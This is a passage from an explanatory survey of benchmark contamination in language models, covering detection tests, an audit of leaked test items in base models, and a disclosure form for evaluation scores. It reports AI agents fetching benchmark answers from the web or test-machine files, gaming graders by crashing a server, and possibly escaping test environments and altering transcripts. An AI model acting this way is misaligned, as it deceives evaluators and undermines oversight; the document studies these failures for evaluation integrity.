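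In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used some problems from mathematics and logic benchmarks in the reinforcement learning of two models and held back others. Five existing contamination tests had average AUCs of 42% to 59%, so most were no better than guessing.

The Self-Critique test prompts a model to solve a problem, then shows it that solution and prompts it for a different one. The test compares how uncertain the model was at each token of the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on a solution that training rewarded. The average AUC was 70% for one model and 64% for the other. Both are better than chance, but at 70% the test still ranks a clean problem as more suspicious than a contaminated one in about three out of ten pairs. The test also requires access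 to some of the model's output probabilities.

Contamination is hard to detect in reasoning models even when the leak happened during ordinary tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most existing detection tests became weaker or fell to near chance on these models.

### What a result entitles an author or reviewer to write

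Authors should claim only what their test measured:

| Test | Works with text output alone? | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | No | "The model probably trained on this file in its published order." | "We found no evidence that the model trained on repeated copies of the file in this order." |
| Completion | Yes | "The model reproduced 40% of the items but none of the new control problems, so it has probably memorized some of them." | "The model did not recite the items." |
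| Token probabilities | No | "The model finds these items more predictable than similar new ones." | "The items were not unusually predictable." |
| ConStat | Yes | "The score is about 10 points higher than results on reworded questions would predict." | "We found no inflation relative to the reference models." |

No positive result in the table shows that the developer cheated. Only ConStat can estimate the size of the inflation, and it does not show that the test items were in the training data. A paper that claims both exposure and inflation needs separate evidence for each.

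Authors should also say how many models and benchmarks they tested. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test will flag about one in 20 clean model-benchmark pairs, so if a paper reports only the two positive results from 40 tests, both may be false positives.

A negative result does not justify calling a benchmark "uncontaminated" or a model "clean". Anand advises treating a negative completion test as weak evidence. How weak depends on how much contamination the test would have detected. Oren and colleagues had experimented with planted test sets, so they could say that the public models were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. An author who has not tried the test on a model with known contamination cannot give such a limit.

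The result also applies only to the version tested, which the paper should name. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that these methods look for past contamination and cannot certify that a model will stay clean.

After a positive result, a reviewer can ask for scores on new or reworded questions, or for a weaker claim, such as dropping the description of the score as zero-shot. But one positive result from a test with an unknown false positive rate is not enough to reject a paper. A reviewer also should not demand proof that a closed model was not trained on the test questions, because no outside test can provide it. An acceptable answer is "We do not know whether the model trained on these items, and a completion test found no sign of it."

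## Rescoring published results: the November 2026 audit of base models

Auditors can also use a completion test to recalculate a score if the test shows which items the model has memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an audit by researchers at Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, did this in November 2026 for four public base models of similar size: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base.

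Baidu had released its model on November 5. At launch, it compared ERNIE with the same three rivals and claimed the best performance at that size, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026), a Chinese news report. Baidu also recommends the model as "a clean research baseline" on its release page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026). The phrase refers to a version saved at the end of pretraining, so that researchers can measure what each later training method adds.

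Leaked tests are especially harmful in a model meant for that use. A training method can appear to work only because the base model had already seen the test problems, as probably happened with the Qwen2.5 models described earlier.

### Letting the model write on

A base model continues whatever text it receives. In an ordinary test, the prompt contains a few solved examples and a new question, and the testing software stops the model once it has answered. The auditors turned off this stopping rule, so the model kept writing until it reached a limit of 256 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

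After solving one HumanEval programming task, ERNIE wrote the next four tasks in the test set, in order and with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a misspelling in the original, "examble". After an item from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it wrote 15 more questions with answer options, and 14 of them matched test items completely.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary completion test provides. Anand found that models can often predict the last few words of a problem, but here the prompt contained no part of the items the model reproduced.

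The auditors counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the full question and the reference answer together with either all the answer options or the accompanying passage. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept rewording. For programming tasks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked did not count. The leak rate is the number of distinct leaked items divided by the number of items in the test set.

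| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
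| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ERNIE's high figures leave little doubt that its training data contained large parts of these test sets. The model reproduced the items in order, so the data probably included them as whole files. The low figures are less informative, as with any completion test. ERNIE's 6.9% on MMLU may also be too low, because output there was limited to 256 tokens, enough for about three more questions, compared with 4,096 on GPQA.

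### Where the matching rule goes wrong

On two of the 20 benchmarks, the results depend heavily on the rule for counting an item as leaked. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who "always got the easier cases" in one sentence and who got the harder cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence can easily write the other without having trained on it. All four models did this for 12.6% to 14.4% of the test, and the audit counted those items as leaked.

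The auditors say these WinoGrande matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still marked the items wrong when rescoring the models. This lowered DeepSeek's WinoGrande score by 10.2 points and accounts for about a third of the 1.5-point drop in its overall average.

HumanEval+ contains the same 164 tasks as HumanEval, with more thorough tests of the model's programs and, for many tasks, a different reference solution. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions, but its output matched the HumanEval+ solutions for only 6.1%, so the strict rule treated nearly all of these tasks as clean. After the adjustment, ERNIE scored 3.66 on HumanEval but 78.66 on HumanEval+.

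The auditors also tried two looser rules, one that required only the question and one that required the question with its options or passage. ERNIE's adjusted average was 60.93 under the first and 62.94 under the second, compared with 68.55 under the strict rule. The four models ranked in the same order under all three rules, so the choice of rule does not explain ERNIE's fall to last place.

### The Anti-Hack score

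To rescore a model, the auditors first tested it in the ordinary way, with the stopping rule back on. They then marked every leaked item wrong, even if the model had answered it correctly, and divided by the full number of items:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items not leaked ÷ all items

Each model's overall score is its unweighted average over the 20 benchmarks. Rescoring lowered ERNIE's overall score from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. Four benchmarks (HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA-Main) account for about 85% of ERNIE's loss.

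*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* presents the Anti-Hack score as a conservative measure that gives no credit for detected leaks. It is so conservative that a model that has leaked 96.3% of a test cannot score more than 3.7% on it, however capable the model is. For heavily leaked benchmarks, the score therefore mostly reflects the leak rate.

### What happens if the leaked items are dropped

The usual alternative is to score the model on only the clean subset, as developers do in their own overlap checks. The audit's figures are detailed enough to calculate this for ERNIE:

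| Benchmark | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100.0 (6 of 6) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97.3 (71 of 73) |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 (227 of about 263) |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50.2 (147 of 293) |

On HumanEval, ERNIE recited 158 of the 164 tasks with their solutions. The other six make up 3.66% of the test, which matches its Anti-Hack score, so it solved all six. On OpenBookQA, it answered 71 of the 73 remaining questions correctly. Its scores are therefore very low if recited items count as failures, but perfect or nearly perfect if those items are excluded.

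The two methods also produce different rankings. The third column below shows the results of the clean-subset calculation on all 20 benchmarks. The fourth shows the average original score on the 12 benchmarks where less than 5% of the items had leaked for every model. These 12 include WinoGrande because its matches are not evidence of a leak.

| Model | Original | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items dropped | 12 benchmarks with few leaks |
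|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84.2 | 84.0 |
| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 79.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 77.9 | 79.9 |

If the leaked items are dropped, ERNIE stays first by about 4 points. On the 12 benchmarks with few detected leaks, it leads by 3 points.

### Why the two methods disagree

In the notation of the earlier worked example, *c* is the leaked share of the test and *U* the model's accuracy on unseen items. Let *V* be the accuracy that the model would have had on the leaked items if they had never leaked. Then

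score without contamination = *c* × *V* + (1 − *c*) × *U*

Marking leaked items wrong sets *V* to zero, which assumes that the model could not have solved any of them unaided. Dropping them sets *V* equal to *U*, which assumes that the leaked items were as hard for the model as the others. If *c* is small, the choice hardly matters. On HumanEval, ERNIE's *c* is 0.963, so almost the entire result depends on *V*, which nobody has measured.

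A *V* of zero is implausible. DeepSeek and Hy3, which recited few HumanEval tasks, scored 76.4 and 88.7 on the benchmark, and a model of similar size and design would presumably have solved most of the tasks too.

But ERNIE's perfect result on the six remaining HumanEval tasks is also weak evidence. A model that solves 76% of such tasks would get all six right about one time in five. These six were probably in ERNIE's training data too, since it reproduced the question for three of them, though not the reference solution. The probe identifies only the items that a model reproduces, so the rest may include many that were also in its training data. If so, *U* is too high, and both methods overstate the uncontaminated score on that part of the test.

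GPQA-Main gives the clearest sign that leaks raised ERNIE's score. ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly (118 of 155) and 50% of the others, a gap far too large to be chance. DeepSeek and MiMo each scored 50.9% on the whole test, about the same as ERNIE on the questions that had not leaked. On GSM8K, ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA there was hardly any gap, perhaps because the questions are easy for all of these models.

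The leaked GPQA questions may also have been easier. Comparing DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores on those 155 questions with their scores on the rest could test this, since neither model recited any of the leaked questions. If both also did much better on the leaked questions, difficulty would explain much of ERNIE's gap. The auditors had the answers needed for this comparison but reported only the totals.

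Another weakness of the Anti-Hack score as a standard measure is that it penalizes a model for reciting items, not for benefiting from having seen them. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, discussed in the previous section, recited far fewer MATH-500 problems than the model it came from. Further training of that kind would raise a model's Anti-Hack score even if the model still benefited from having seen the items. Developers could also raise the score deliberately by training a model to stop after its answer.

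The audit therefore shows that ERNIE was trained on large parts of several tests and that its scores on them should not count as evidence of ability. This does not mean that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. Baidu's claim to first place may even be true, but Baidu would need results on tests outside ERNIE's training data to support it.

### Replies from the developers

Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. On November 24 it released the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview (TechNode, *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context*, 2026). Judging by its name, this is probably a further-trained version of the model the auditors tested, in which case it may have inherited the leaks. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Tencent or Xiaomi has responded.

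Baidu could settle some of the open questions by searching its 33.5 trillion tokens of training data for the test sets and reporting how many copies it found and where they came from. Copies from a crawl of public code sites would suggest that a filter failed, while copies in a specially prepared part of the data would be harder to explain. The audit offers no evidence on whether the leak was deliberate.

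### Writing new items

The most direct way to estimate *V* is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems. A model whose GSM8K score comes from memorized items should do worse on the new set. Bean and colleagues cite this kind of evidence for GSM8K contamination.

Fresh problems would be a good test of ERNIE's programming ability, but a set the size of HumanEval (164 problems) would give only a rough estimate. If the true accuracy were 80%, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

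The new set also has to match the old one in difficulty. If every model scores 5 points lower on it, the most likely explanation is that the questions are harder. ConStat uses reference models to correct for this. Comparing against models older than the benchmark works similarly, because those models cannot have trained on it.

Jacovi and colleagues pointed out that new questions do not stay new, so GSM1k could be a good check on 2024 models but a poor one on 2026 models. New questions in the same format also do not reveal benchmaxxing, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on both the old and new questions.

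### Changing familiar tasks

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, takes 89 software engineering tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. For example, a changed task may require all filenames to be lowercase. MaxxBench also updates the reference solutions and tests to match.

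*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two further-trained models, measuring the share of attempts that passed:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (from the Chinese company Moonshot) | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

The auditors conclude that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. That is plausible, but an extra requirement can also make a task harder for any model. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether a model without exposure to DeepSWE does about as well on both versions. The results also do not show that one of the two models is more overfitted than the other. With only 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference between their drops could easily be chance, and Kimi was ahead on both versions.

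Editing a task can also show whether a model has memorized a specific detail of it. Terminal-Bench tasks, which a model carries out by typing computer commands, come with tests hidden from the model. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in these tests as if they were part of its instructions. The previous model, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

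The auditors repeated part of this work with one attempt per task. When the models solved 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule in nine of them, and K3 in one. When the auditors asked the models to list their instructions for 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule in 34, and K3 in six. One of these tasks was to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed exactly the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task did not mention any.

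Some of these statements may be good guesses, since choirs have conventional vocal ranges and asking a model to list instructions can lead it to fill gaps. An automatic judge also did the counting. The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was only guessing at unstated requirements should drop the guess when the instructions contradict it. Harder tasks cannot explain this result, as they could a lower score on changed tasks, but the result does not show how many points memorization added.

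### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for unequal preparation by giving every model the same practice before the test, which removed the advantage of newer base models described earlier. They separated newer from older models at November 2023 because developers' reports had by then begun to mention methods such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

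For MMLU, the practice material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Each model went through the material three times before the test. The team then fitted the equation

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* its pretraining compute, *c*ₑ the point at which more compute begins to help, and *r* the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. The coefficient α is the gain from additional compute.

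The team also tested whether the method removes an advantage with a known cause. Using only older models, it trained some on the practice material and compared them with the same models without that training. It then trained all the models on the full practice material.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Advantage before equal practice | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
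| Newer models against older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice against those without | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with practice against those without | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The older models gained most from the practice, and several that had scored at chance improved by 10 points or more. The newer models gained little, presumably because their pretraining data already included similar material.

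The method measures something different from the Anti-Hack score. It shows how models compare after equal preparation, which is usually what researchers want to know when they claim that a new architecture or training method is better. It does not estimate what any of the models would have scored with less preparation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that this method has practical limits. The evaluator has to pay for the extra training, and many tasks may lack suitable training data. If a developer used private data, others may be unable to give other models equivalent training. The evaluator also needs the weights, which rules out closed models.

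Equal practice probably would not correct a leak as large as ERNIE's. In the team's own check, the advantage came from practice problems, and no model had memorized the test. Three rounds of practice on other programming tasks would improve the rival models but would not remove the 158 solutions ERNIE has memorized. An evaluator would also need new test items.

### Retiring a benchmark

When too many items have leaked or are faulty, the only option left is to stop using the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

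It examined 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the task did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct program failed if it used any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.
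- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These faults increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. A model trained on the official solution may have memorized the required function name, which other models could produce only by a lucky guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could pass these tasks only with inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best at the time. Further gains would then have been as likely to reflect memorization as skill, which is a good reason to stop comparing leading models on the benchmark.

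OpenAI's evidence of contamination is less complete than its evidence of faulty tests. When GPT-5 questioned the three models, as described earlier, it had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details, so another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. OpenAI published convincing examples for all three models but did not report what share of tasks each had memorized. Nobody can use its account to rescore earlier results the way the auditors rescored the four base models.

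Retiring a benchmark also leaves earlier results uncorrected. Papers that used SWE-bench Verified to show that one method beats another remain in the literature, with no indication of which ones depend on leaked or faulty tasks. The replacement benchmark may have its own defects, as SWE-bench Pro did.

OpenAI's argument is about leading models at their current level. A researcher comparing two small models whose training data is public could still search that data for the official fixes, leave out the tasks with known faults, and get a meaningful result from the rest.

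## A disclosure record attached to each score

When a benchmark turns out to be leaked or faulty, readers must work out which published scores they can still trust. This would be easier if each score came with a record of what the evaluator did about contamination. Angulo and colleagues published a form for such a record in August 2026. It has four fields, and authors may answer "unknown" when they cannot tell whether a model had seen the test.

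Each record describes one score, rather than a model or a benchmark, because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The score can depend on the harness (the software that runs the test and gives the model its tools), the number of attempts, the choice of items and whether the model could look up answers. Leaderboards usually publish only the model's name and the score.

### Five types of contamination

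Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by how information about the answer reaches the model. Four of the five types happen through training and differ in what the training data contained: the test item, its source material, the event that settled its answer, or many similar items. In the fifth, the model gets the answer during the test.

| Type | Example | Remedy that does not stop it | Remedy that can help |
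|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A web crawl picks up the benchmark's questions and answers | – | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | A private genetics test draws on published case reports, which are in the training data | Keeping the items private | Track the sources, or write questions that require combining several of them |
| Temporal | A model must predict which gene causes a disease, but its training data includes the later discovery | Checking the item's sources, which are older than the discovery | Ask about things still unknown at the training cutoff |
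| Distributional | A model solves new word problems because it knows the template, and fails when the names or numbers change | Writing new items after the cutoff | Compare scores on original and altered items |
| Acquired | An agent finds the benchmark's answers on the web during the test | Every remedy that concerns training data | Isolate the model and review its transcripts |

Contamination is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the leak, and derivative if it would not. Reworded and translated test items therefore count as direct contamination. SWE-bench Verified also has a derivative contamination problem, because its official fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

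For distributional contamination, the evaluator decides before scoring how to alter the items without changing the skill they test, for example by renaming people or adding an irrelevant sentence. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and altered items, with their margins of error. A gap larger than chance would explain is evidence of contamination but not proof, since the changes may have made the items harder.

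Evaluators often test for temporal contamination by looking for a drop in scores on items newer than the model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues) found that this drop depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model could show a very different pattern from fill-in-the-blank questions based on the same material. A steady score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that contamination did not affect scores on the older items.

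The main claim behind the five types is that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. This is convincing for the other three training routes, since the case reports in the genetics example are public even when the test is private. The claim is a little too strong for acquired contamination, because a private test set also stops an agent from looking up the items online. Wang and colleagues recommend private test sets partly for this reason. But the agent may still find the items' source documents, or an answer file left on the test machine.

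### The four fields

The form asks for the following information about each score:

1. **Strata.** Authors report results for subgroups of the test, such as rare diseases or languages with little training data, with the number of items and a margin of error for each. A good average can hide very poor results on a small group.
2. **Elicitation budget.** Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Authors name the harness and its version, the limit on computation, the number of attempts and how they combined or chose between attempts. Otherwise, a claim that a model cannot do a task may only mean that the evaluator gave up too early.
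3. **Contamination controls.** Authors give a status for each of the five types.
4. **Regeneration.** Authors state whether a published procedure exists for generating new items. MedPhysBench, described earlier, has one.

The status of each type is "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An author who writes "unknown" should give one of three reasons. "Unverifiable" means no author could know, for instance because nobody can check the developer's stated training cutoff. "Not assessed" means the author could have checked but did not. "Withheld" means the author knows but must keep the answer confidential.

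The reason for an "unknown" entry matters because authors can investigate some types of contamination much more easily than others. Anyone who runs a test can alter its items or read the transcripts, so "unknown" for distributional or acquired contamination usually means that nobody checked. Checking for direct, derivative or temporal contamination often requires training data that only the developer can search. If many papers marked the same model "unverifiable", readers would know what to ask its developer.

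Acquired contamination gets a single status that covers three possibilities. The agent may find the answer in the test environment (for example, in a file or the history of a code repository), find it on the web, or break out of the environment to reach it. The status is "controlled" only if authors have dealt with every possibility that applies, "not controlled" if they have left any of them open, and "unknown" in all other cases. A model with no tools or other access to outside information gets "not applicable".

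Telling the model not to look for answers does not count as a control, because the evaluator would be relying on the model's obedience.

### A record for a genetics benchmark

Angulo and colleagues illustrate the form with a test in which an agent uses medical literature to find the gene behind a patient's rare disease. Shortened, the record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Four published subgroups, each with its size and margin of error |
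| Elicitation budget | A fixed version of the harness, one attempt, temperature 0 (which minimizes randomness), no retrieval during scoring |
| Direct | Controlled: the scored items are not public with their labels, and the files contain a canary string |
| Derivative | Not controlled: the items come from case reports that search engines index |
| Temporal | Unknown: developers report their own training cutoffs, and nobody can verify them |
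| Distributional | Not controlled: the benchmark measures the gap between the normal items and a harder version |
| Acquired | Controlled: network off and transcripts reviewed, but no boundary monitoring |
| Regeneration | The items exist, but no program for generating new ones is public |

The form comes with a validator, a program that checks completed records for missing or weak entries. It flags this record because of the entry for acquired contamination. Under the rule above, that entry should be "unknown" instead of "controlled" if there was no boundary monitoring, which means checking from outside that the agent stayed within its test environment, for example by recording network traffic. Monitoring matters because isolation can fail, and an agent that has escaped may also be able to alter its own transcript.

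The mistake is easy to make, since this evaluator did more than most by turning off the network and reading the transcripts. The rule may be too strict for weaker models, which are unlikely to break out of the test environment. If few evaluators can monitor the boundary, "unknown" will cover both careful tests like this one and tests that nobody checked, and readers will need the notes to tell them apart.

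In the entry for direct contamination, "controlled" means only that somebody took precautions, which may not have worked. Canary strings, for example, have often failed. The form also has no separate entry for indirect leaks through user input, so a careful author would mention the company's data terms in the note.

### Why each run needs its own entry

A benchmark's creator can describe its sources once, and the description will stay true. But the creator cannot know whether someone else's agent will later find the answers, because that depends on the agent, its search tools and the settings of the run.

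In mid-2025, Han and colleagues counted how often each of three Perplexity search agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark it was being tested on from Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, all three did so for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was around 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset pages.

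The Perplexity agents scored better on the HLE questions for which they had found a copy, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about 0.034 × 15 = 0.5 points to the whole HLE score. This is small, though competing models are sometimes only a point or two apart on HLE.

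Blocking one site leaves copies on blogs and in papers, and some people who re-uploaded HLE and GPQA had cut out the canary strings. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. This lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that newer pages had helped, but the filter depended on dates that some pages lack. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search engines' date filters are not reliable enough for testing forecasts of past events, and recommends stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web with dated pages.

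Wang and colleagues found much larger differences between agents in 2026. They checked whether any page that an agent visited contained both the question and its answer:

| Agent | Benchmark | Questions with the answer on a visited page | Score with search | Score without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | MedQA | 60% | 99% | 97% |
| Step Deep Research | MedQA | 9% | 93% | 92% |
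| Valyu Deep Research | MedQA | 0% | 87% | – |
| Valyu Deep Research | PubMedQA | 78% | – | – |

The MedQA figures are for the same 100 medical exam questions. Valyu appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, instead of the open web. That protected it from contamination on MedQA but not on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Labeling all MedQA scores contaminated, or all Valyu scores clean, would therefore be misleading.

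Exposure is also a poor measure of how much a score is inflated. Gemini had the highest exposure on MedQA but scored only 2 points higher with search than without, because it could already answer nearly all the questions correctly. Finding an answer can matter more on harder tests. Wang and colleagues followed another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, step by step through MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. They counted steps without an answer as wrong, so part of the increase may come from the agent giving an answer for the first time.

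Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It appears to come from Tongyi's scores on HLE, which were 24.8% on 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches found no benchmark-related links. With so few questions, chance could easily explain the gap. Tongyi also found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

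Government evaluators have found lookups in their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST used a language model to search old transcripts for cheating and had people confirm the cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 had taken three solutions from the web and o3 had taken one. None of the other models had done this. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code with the bug already fixed. Agents had also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file on the test machine, so turning off internet access would not have prevented every lookup.

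These cases made up at most 0.3% of the transcripts for either benchmark, although NIST describes the figures as lower bounds. NIST separates these cases from "grader gaming", in which a model tricks the scoring program without learning the answer. Grader gaming was more common on one test, where models succeeded in 4.8% of attempts by crashing a server instead of using the intended security flaw. Angulo and colleagues exclude grader gaming from their form because it needs a different remedy, namely better scoring. A score could therefore be invalid even if its record is marked "controlled" for all five types.

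CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the strongest argument for recording the settings of each run. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow access, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts. It has since decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to software installation and approved sites.

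### What authors disclose now

Angulo and colleagues studied what authors already report. Two people who had not helped design the form read 41 documents: 12 developers' system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. Three of the documents did not qualify, which left 38.

In each document, the coders looked only at the first score for a model's capability in the main text. They recorded whether the authors had fully reported each part of the form, partly reported it or left it out, or whether it did not apply. The table gives the results, along with how often the coders agreed on the 29 documents they read after a practice round:

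| Part of the form | Fully reported | At least partly reported | Coders agreed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

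No document covered all five types of contamination. The 5% for direct contamination represents only two documents. The 5% for acquired contamination represents one document out of the 21 in which the model could reach outside information, and one coder had wanted to exclude that document.

Benchmark papers were the most open. No system card fully reported any of the eight parts, although Angulo and colleagues had expected system cards to describe elicitation better than benchmark papers do. The audit's method partly explains this result. A system card may cover dozens of tests in little space, and the coders ignored precautions that applied only to tests after the first. A developer could describe its contamination checks for SWE-bench in detail and get no credit if the card began with a different benchmark. The audit therefore measures how well authors document a typical score rather than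 the most they disclose.

The percentages are also uncertain because the coders often disagreed. One of the form's creators, who knew what the team had predicted, settled the 98 disputed entries. The room for bias was limited, since the team had already saved the agreement figures and the creator chose the higher and lower codes in fairly similar numbers. But depending on these decisions, the rate for strata could have been anywhere from 14% to 51%, and the rate for acquired contamination anywhere from 0% to 45%.

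### Why the coders disagreed

Kappa measures how much better two coders agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version gives partial credit when one coder chooses "partly reported" and the other chooses a neighbouring code. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight parts of the form, with a median of 0.21. When one coder read five documents a second time, the two sets of codes had a kappa of 0.84, so careless reading alone does not explain the low values.

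Kappa can also be low because nearly every answer is the same. The coders agreed on 79% of the entries for derivative contamination, but they marked almost all of them "absent", and two people who nearly always give the same answer will agree that often by chance. A measure less sensitive to this problem gave 0.89. The coders could evidently recognize when authors said nothing about derivative contamination, but there were too few positive cases to tell whether they would agree on what counts as reporting it.

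Combining all eight parts gives a kappa of 0.46, compared with about 0.2 within the separate parts. The higher kappa does not reflect better agreement, since observed agreement with partial credit was 0.759 either way. Kappa rose because chance agreement fell from an average of 0.693 to 0.554 when the team pooled parts with very different patterns of answers.

Agreement on strata and acquired contamination was low on both measures, so rare answers cannot explain the disagreement. The coders often disagreed about whether the acquired contamination question applied. During the study, the team told both coders that any source outside the model's weights counts, including a file system or a search index. Eighteen disagreements remained, ten of them about whether the question applied.

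An author filling in the form has an easier job than the coders, who had to infer the settings from documents written for another purpose. But the author still has to decide whether the model had access to outside information, so two authors with the same setup might answer differently, one writing "not applicable" and the other "not controlled". Angulo and colleagues wrote the rule for combining the three possibilities to address this problem, after seeing the disagreements. They have not yet tested the rule, whether authors can complete the form consistently, or whether readers understand the results. For now, the notes in a record are more useful than a count of the types it marks "controlled".

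### Other reporting formats

The form overlaps with three earlier formats, none of which records whether a model looked up answers in a particular run.

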